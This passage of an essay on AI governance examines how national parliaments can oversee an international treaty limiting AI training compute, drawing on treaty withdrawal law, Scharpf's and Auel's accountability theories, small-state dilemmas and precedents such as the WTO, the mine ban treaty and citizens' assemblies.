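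Congress can also cancel a treaty's effect in American law by passing a conflicting statute, but the president can veto the statute, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A president, by contrast, can leave a treaty without anyone's agreement. If a president agreed to a new AI limit that most of Congress opposed, Congress would therefore gain little leverage by threatening to leave.

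In January 2017, Britain's Supreme Court limited ministers' power to withdraw from treaties. The government had planned to start the country's exit from the EU under the royal prerogative, and Gina Miller challenged the plan. The judges ruled eight to three that ministers needed an act of parliament, because a 1972 statute had made EU law a source of rights in Britain and ministers could not remove those rights by giving notice of withdrawal.

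Parliament passed a very short act that March. The House of Lords had added two amendments, one promising Parliament a vote on the final terms, but the Commons removed both. Parliament thus decided whether the government could give notice but attached no conditions.

The *Miller* judgment did not affect withdrawal from most treaties. Ministers can still use the prerogative to leave a treaty if doing so does not change domestic law. If a British statute set its own limit on AI training to carry out a treaty, that limit would remain in force after Britain left, so ministers could probably withdraw without a vote in Parliament. If the statute instead applied whatever limit the treaty body set, leaving would cut off a source of British law, and the argument for requiring an act of Parliament would be much stronger. Under this second kind of statute, Parliament would have less control over each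 new limit but perhaps more over withdrawal.

### Approving changes in advance

Requiring every parliament to approve a new threshold would make the treaty fall behind the technology, but letting two governments change it overnight would soon produce rules that no parliament had approved. The ozone procedure is a reasonable compromise on timing. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the vote, and the change normally takes effect six months after the official notice. By the estimate above, a training limit would loosen threefold during that year, which is tolerable if the parties plan for it.

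Parliaments could also approve a range for the training limit in the original treaty. If the technical staff could move the limit anywhere between 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations, they could keep up with average progress for about two years before needing a new vote. A floor of 10²² would give them a little over four years. Changes in scope, such as extending the limits from training new models to running existing ones, could still require ratification, as adding new chemicals does under the ozone treaty.

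It makes sense to let officials tighten a limit faster than they can loosen it. If they tighten it by mistake, a company loses some months, but if they loosen it by mistake, someone may train a dangerous model and release copies that nobody can recall. MIRI's 30-day emergency power is sensible for this reason, though the treaty should forbid its repeated use without the Council's approval.

Notice periods help a parliament only if its members use them. During the six months before a vote, a committee could question the government and, in countries with a system like Denmark's, give it a mandate.

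An expiry date often does not give parliaments a second vote on a treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 a conference of its members extended it indefinitely, and national parliaments did not have to ratify the decision because the treaty already let the conference make it. New START allowed one extension of up to five years. When the United States and Russia agreed to use it in 2021, both houses of the Russian parliament voted on the extension, but the US Senate did not. A parliament that wants a second vote should say so when it first approves the treaty.

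When Congress approved US membership of the World Trade Organization in 1994, it allowed its members to force a vote on withdrawal every five years. The House of Representatives rejected withdrawal by 363 votes to 56 in 2000 and by 338 to 86 in 2005. These votes gave critics a regular chance to debate membership without putting the agreement at much risk, since membership continues unless Congress acts.

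For an AI treaty, it would be safer to put an expiry date on the power to change the limits than on the limits themselves. The EU's AI Act similarly gives the Commission the power to revise the Act's computing threshold for five years at a time, and the European Parliament or the Council can block a revision within three months or refuse to renew the power. National parliaments could likewise approve a treaty body's powers for a fixed period. If they did not renew those powers, the last approved limits would stay in force, so a deadlock would leave the treaty out of date but would not end it.

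## What is oversight worth in a country that cannot change the outcome?

A parliament may be unable to change a treaty for two reasons. Its government may have negotiated the treaty with dozens of others, all of which would have to agree to reopen the text. Or larger countries may have written the treaty without its government and then invited others to join. In the first case, the minister knows things that parliament does not, such as which concessions the government made and why. In the second, the minister may have learned the terms from the same published text as everyone else. Members can question the minister in both cases, but about different conduct.

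### When every government is responsible

In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf gave a bleak account of the first case. He imagined three countries with a problem none could solve alone. Without an agreement, policy stays at 0. Voters in country A want a policy of 1, voters in B want 3 and voters in C want 5. Each country's loss is the distance between the policy and what its voters want.

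| Policy | Loss to A | Loss to B | Loss to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no agreement) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 3, with B and C each paying A one unit | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

If voters held their negotiators strictly to these wishes, there would be no agreement. A policy of 3 does the least damage overall, but A would veto it because A loses less with no agreement. The payments solve this by making A as well off as if it had got its way, while B and C still do better than they would at 1. Only B's voters get the policy they asked for, and they have to pay for it.

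To find this agreement, the negotiators must tell one another frankly what they want and what they could live with. Scharpf thought they would do so only if they trusted each other and worked largely out of public view. The opposition at home can then claim that the government should have got more, and the government can reply that it got the best deal available. As in the earlier numerical example, parliament cannot check whether this is true. Scharpf concluded that, because all the governments share responsibility for the result, no single one "could in truth be held politically accountable" for it.

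He also argued that the objection applies fully only to agreements on problems that a country could have solved at home. On other problems, voters cannot reasonably expect to get their first choice, but they can ask whether the agreement is better for the country than no agreement, and whether it comes as close to the country's wishes as the other governments' positions allowed. Parliament can often answer only the first of these questions on its own.

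Scharpf's later work makes it doubtful that ministers can escape punishment by blaming their partners. In *Problem Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (2006), he pointed out that voters "are not obliged to be fair", so they punish a government for an unpopular European policy even if that government voted against it. He added in *Legitimacy in the Multilevel European Polity* (2009) that citizens seldom know which rules came from Brussels, and that their own government is the only one they can vote out. This seems at odds with Moravcsik's evidence that ministers sometimes found it useful to lose a vote in Brussels. Perhaps the excuse persuades a lobby that follows a particular vote, but not an electorate that only notices the results.

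Voters who punish a government for something it could not have prevented still give ministers a reason to be careful, since no minister can predict which results will matter at the next election. But those voters are not judging the government's conduct. Scharpf worried in 1998 that results such as unemployment, or even floods and earthquakes, would come to decide elections whether or not the government was responsible.

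Scharpf's argument changes when a government had no say in a decision. In *Legitimacy Intermediation in the Multilevel European Polity and Its Collapse* (2012), he argues that national governments had long protected the EU from protest by taking responsibility at home for rules they had helped to make. This broke down in the euro crisis, when citizens felt the effects of decisions that bodies such as the European Central Bank had made without their governments. Countries that joined the EU late had a milder version of the problem from the start, because they had to accept many existing laws that they had not helped to write and could rarely change.

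### What questions can still achieve

The political scientist Katrin Auel thinks researchers judge parliaments too much by their power to change decisions. In *Democratic Accountability and National Parliaments* (2007), she argues that most parliaments make little use of formal rights to instruct ministers because these rights fit badly with parliamentary government. She considers debating in public and making the government answer for itself at least as important. Auel distinguishes monitoring, which is finding out what the government did, from political scrutiny, which is judging it. She also treats the majority and the opposition as separate agents of the voters. This matters because members of the governing parties can question ministers in private and have good reason to keep quiet about what they learn, whereas the opposition has good reason to publicise it.

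Auel's argument implies that a committee examining a treaty does useful work if it makes the government reveal its position, explain its concessions and answer questions in public, even though the text stays the same. Benz (2004) gives another reason not to equate oversight with control, since a parliament that binds its government too tightly may cause the country to lose in the negotiations. Sprungk (2010) adds that accountability depends on the quality of scrutiny, not the quantity. One hearing at which a minister has to produce the instructions sent to the embassy is worth more than ten at which the minister reads out a summary of the treaty.

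Such questions are most informative where the government has least influence. Suppose that half of all governments press hard for a better clause and half do not. In a powerful country, a government that presses hard gets the better clause 80 per cent of the time, and one that does not gets it 20 per cent of the time. If the clause turns out badly, there is only a 20 per cent chance that the government pressed hard, so voters can judge it fairly well by the result. In a small country, the success rates might be 30 and 20 per cent. After a bad result, the chance that the government pressed hard is then 47 per cent, close to the 50 per cent voters would have assumed beforehand. To judge their government, these voters need a committee that can read its letters and proposals.

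In a small country, oversight is mainly a way of judging ministers, because the committee can do little to improve the treaty itself. On the same figures, even if its questions made every idle government work hard, the clause would improve in only one case in ten, compared with six in ten in the powerful country.

Auel's argument does not fully answer Scharpf's. A committee can compare the government's opening position with the final text and ask about every difference, but it cannot tell whether another government was bluffing. It may also have no way to sanction the minister. If the governing parties have a secure majority and voters care about other things, a minister can give a poor explanation and face nothing worse than uncomfortable questions. This barely meets Bovens's definition of accountability, and only because consequences remain possible.

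### A small state and a treaty written by two powers

Suppose the United States and China conclude a treaty like MIRI's draft and invite other countries to join. One invited country is a democracy of five million people, with two large data centres and no leading AI company. Members will sell advanced chips only to one another, so staying out would be expensive. The treaty's limits apply to every member, but only the two founders can vote to change them.

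Fear of having no treaty could push Congress into accepting harsh terms, but it should have less effect on the small country's parliament. The treaty probably fails if Congress refuses consent, whereas if the small country's parliament refuses, the United States and China are still parties and most of the danger is still removed. Members of parliament would mainly weigh the loss of chips against the burden of inspections. They would also have to consider that companies might move dangerous work to countries outside the treaty, and that MIRI's draft would let treaty parties attack a data centre used for such work.

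| What parliament can judge | Evidence it can ask for | What it cannot find out or change |
|---|---|---|
| The position the government took before the text was final | Letters and proposals to Washington and Beijing | Whether a better argument would have worked |
| The allies it sought | Joint proposals and records of meetings with similar countries | Whether a larger group would have won better terms |
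| The concessions it made in order to join | Its terms of entry, compared with those of other new members | The least that the founders would have accepted |
| Its use of national discretion | The draft statute, with its penalties, appeals and rules for inspectors | The training limits |
| The choice to join | Estimates of the cost of staying out | How the founders will change the limits later |

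This parliament can answer Scharpf's first question, whether joining is better than staying out, for itself. On the second, the minister has an unusually good excuse. A government that did not attend the talks conceded nothing in them, and its claim that Washington and Beijing refused to change the text is probably true. But it may have done very little to influence them beforehand. If a similar country's government sent detailed proposals and this one sent only a note of congratulation, parliament learns that its ministers made little effort.

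The small parliament has real control over matters that the treaty leaves to national discretion, because it can amend the statute that carries out the treaty. The government is also most tempted to mislead members about these matters. Ministers might say that the treaty requires secret hearings for companies that lose their permits, when they merely prefer them. The French government did much the same when it asked Brussels to demand steel cuts that it wanted itself. If the treaty is published, members can check the claim by reading it, and a small country's lawyers can do this as well as anyone's.

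A vote to join would not cover limits that the founders set later. In Scharpf's view, parliaments' approval of the EU treaties likewise did not justify how judges later interpreted them. Before voting, members of parliament could require the government to report every change and hold a debate on whether to stay in. They would still have no say in the new limits, but ministers would have to defend accepting them.

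Giving the country a vote in the treaty's council would do more for accountability than for control. With one vote in 150, the country would often lose, and its citizens might not feel that the result was theirs. Scharpf borrows a thought experiment from the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, in which Germany absorbs Denmark and someone tells the Danes not to worry because they will have full representation in the German parliament. Weiler's point is that people accept defeat by a majority only if they feel they belong to the same political community. But the country's government would receive the drafts, speak in the debates and cast a recorded vote, and parliament could ask about all three.

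Some small countries have more influence than their size suggests. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, so a treaty that restricted chip production would need Dutch help. The Dutch parliament could reasonably expect its ministers to have won something in return.

### Can a treaty improve democracy at home?

Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik argue in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009) that international decisions do not always weaken democracy, which challenges the argument so far. They treat popular participation as one of several democratic values, along with restraining special interests, protecting minorities and fostering informed debate. Democracies already give up some participation to promote the other values when they set up constitutional courts and independent central banks, and international bodies can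 promote those values too.

Their main example is trade. Members of Congress used to set American tariffs by trading favours for their local industries, and tariffs reached a record in 1930. From 1934 the president could negotiate tariff cuts in return for cuts abroad, which gave exporters a reason to fight protection. This develops Moravcsik's earlier point that a leader may serve the public better if lobbies cannot easily reach them. On minority rights, they cite the European Court of Human Rights, which had issued more than 8,000 judgments, about 80 per cent in favour of the person who complained.

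The argument fits AI in one respect. A company choosing where to build a data centre can press a small country for weaker safety rules, because it can threaten to build elsewhere and the benefits of strict rules go mostly to foreigners. The threat would not work if every country applied the same rules.

In other respects it fits badly. Keohane and his co-authors expect international bodies to help democracy mainly where most members are well-functioning democracies, but one of the two founders here is China. They expressly set aside whether powerful countries dominate weak ones, which is the small state's chief complaint. They think people in small, homogeneous countries can monitor their governments more easily, although such countries may also have more participation to lose.

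Gartzke and Naoi (2011), in *Multilateralism and Democracy*, reply that a country is democratic because of representation, not good results, since an autocracy can also provide public goods. They also doubt that the results will be good, because lobbies that have captured a national government will try to capture an international body too. They cite research finding that bank donations influenced congressional votes on funding for the International Monetary Fund, and studies of foreign aid as a way to buy votes at the United Nations and the International Whaling Commission. In their view, powerful states create international bodies largely to affect weaker states. That is too simple for a frontier AI treaty, which would restrict American and Chinese companies more than anyone else's, but it describes the voting rules in MIRI's draft fairly well.

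In *Constitutional Democracy and World Politics* (2011), Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik answer that their critics misquoted them. They had called participation one value among several, and Gartzke and Naoi replaced the word with "representation". Limiting participation can make a government more representative, for instance by weakening a lobby. Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik concede that nobody yet knows when special interests capture international bodies more easily than national governments.

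They are right about the misquotation, but correcting it does not answer the objection about consent, much of which they accept in their original article. They write there that it would be undemocratic for a well-meaning elite institution to keep overriding what an informed public wants, and they defend American membership of the World Trade Organization partly because Congress approved it. Good results can therefore be a reason for a parliament to join a treaty, but they cannot replace its decision. The strength of a parliament's consent also depends on its alternatives. A parliament that votes yes because its hospitals and universities would otherwise lose access to chips has consented in a weaker sense than one that could comfortably have refused.

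### Help from other parliaments and from courts

A committee that cannot check its minister's account of a negotiation can ask committees in other countries what their ministers said. If one minister claims that every partner insisted on a clause, but three partners' ministers have told their own parliaments that they opposed it, the committee can reject the excuse. This is the most direct remedy for the gap that Scharpf identified, and it takes little effort.

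National parliaments in the EU can also act together formally. If enough of them object within eight weeks that a proposed law should be left to the member states, the Commission has to reconsider it. This has happened three times. The Commission withdrew a proposal on the right to strike in 2012, but it went ahead with a European public prosecutor in 2013 and with new rules on workers posted abroad in 2016. The main advantage of this kind of cooperation is that the members who take part answer to their own voters, although nobody answers for what the parliaments decide jointly.

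Parliaments find it harder to cooperate on oversight when governments share secrets. DCAF, a Geneva centre that studies how states govern their armed and security forces, describes a "double democratic deficit" in the use of force under international auspices, because oversight is weak both nationally and internationally. Parliamentarians have occasionally overcome this. In 2006 and 2007 Dick Marty, a Swiss senator, investigated secret CIA prisons for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly. He could not compel anyone to testify, and relied on flight records and confidential sources. He concluded that Poland and Romania had hosted prisons, which both governments denied. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled against both countries. A similar inquiry might show whether governments were using AI inspections to spy on companies, but it would probably report years later.

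Courts can sometimes change rules that a country had no part in making. After the attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council required every state to freeze the assets of people the Council had listed as suspected of links to terrorism. Keohane and his co-authors treat this as a case of an international body damaging democracy, because those listed had no hearing. In Europe the measures affected about 450 individuals and institutions. A lower EU court at first deferred to the Security Council, but in 2008 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman who had had no chance to answer the evidence against him. The next year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list.

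Judges do not answer to voters, but they have to give reasons, and a legislature can often change the law they applied, though this is much harder if the law is a treaty. Courts are also more useful to some people than to others. A company that lost its permit to train a model could ask a court in the small state whether the agency had given it a fair hearing. A citizen who thought the training limits were too loose would usually have no right to sue. Scharpf saw a related bias in the EU, where judges can strike down a national regulation but cannot write an EU-wide one to replace it.

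### Coalitions, assemblies and conventions

Countries without much power can also negotiate as a group. In 1996 Canada invited governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines to negotiate outside the usual UN forum, where any member could block an agreement. They finished a treaty within about a year, and 122 countries signed it in December 1997. The United States, China and Russia have never joined, and since 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn because they fear Russia.

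A coalition of middle powers on AI would have the same weakness. Its members could set rules for AI models sold in their own markets, but they could not stop an American or Chinese company from training a dangerous one. They might do better by jointly negotiating the terms on which they would join a treaty between the United States and China, particularly if the group included the Netherlands. Each government would answer to its own parliament, but the coalition's position would be a compromise, so governments could still make excuses that their parliaments cannot verify, though on a smaller scale.

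Citizens' assemblies bring together people chosen by lot to hear evidence and make recommendations. The best-known success is Ireland's, whose 99 members recommended in 2017 that the country relax its ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee examined the proposals, and voters approved the change by about two to one in 2018. A worldwide version has achieved much less. In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people presented a declaration to the UN climate summit in Glasgow, where the negotiators had no duty to respond.

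Members of citizens' assemblies answer to nobody, since no one elected them or can remove them. Their recommendations can still give a parliament evidence it lacks about what ordinary people think after studying a difficult subject. The small state's parliament could commission an assembly on whether to join the AI treaty, but this would only be a consultation unless the parliament also required the minister to reply to the assembly's report in committee.

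Some campaigners want to go further and have an open convention draft an AI treaty, with delegates from many countries and perhaps from outside government. Nobody has yet held one. Small countries would be present when the text was written, which NGOs never achieved at the Council of Europe. But the delegates would answer only to whoever had sent them, and the United States and China could ignore the result.

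The closest precedent is the convention that prepared the EU's draft constitution in 2002 and 2003. About 70 of its 105 members sat in national parliaments or the European Parliament, and it debated in public. The drafting was less open because a small presidium controlled the text. Its chairman, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, had helped plan the European Monetary System in secret 25 years earlier.
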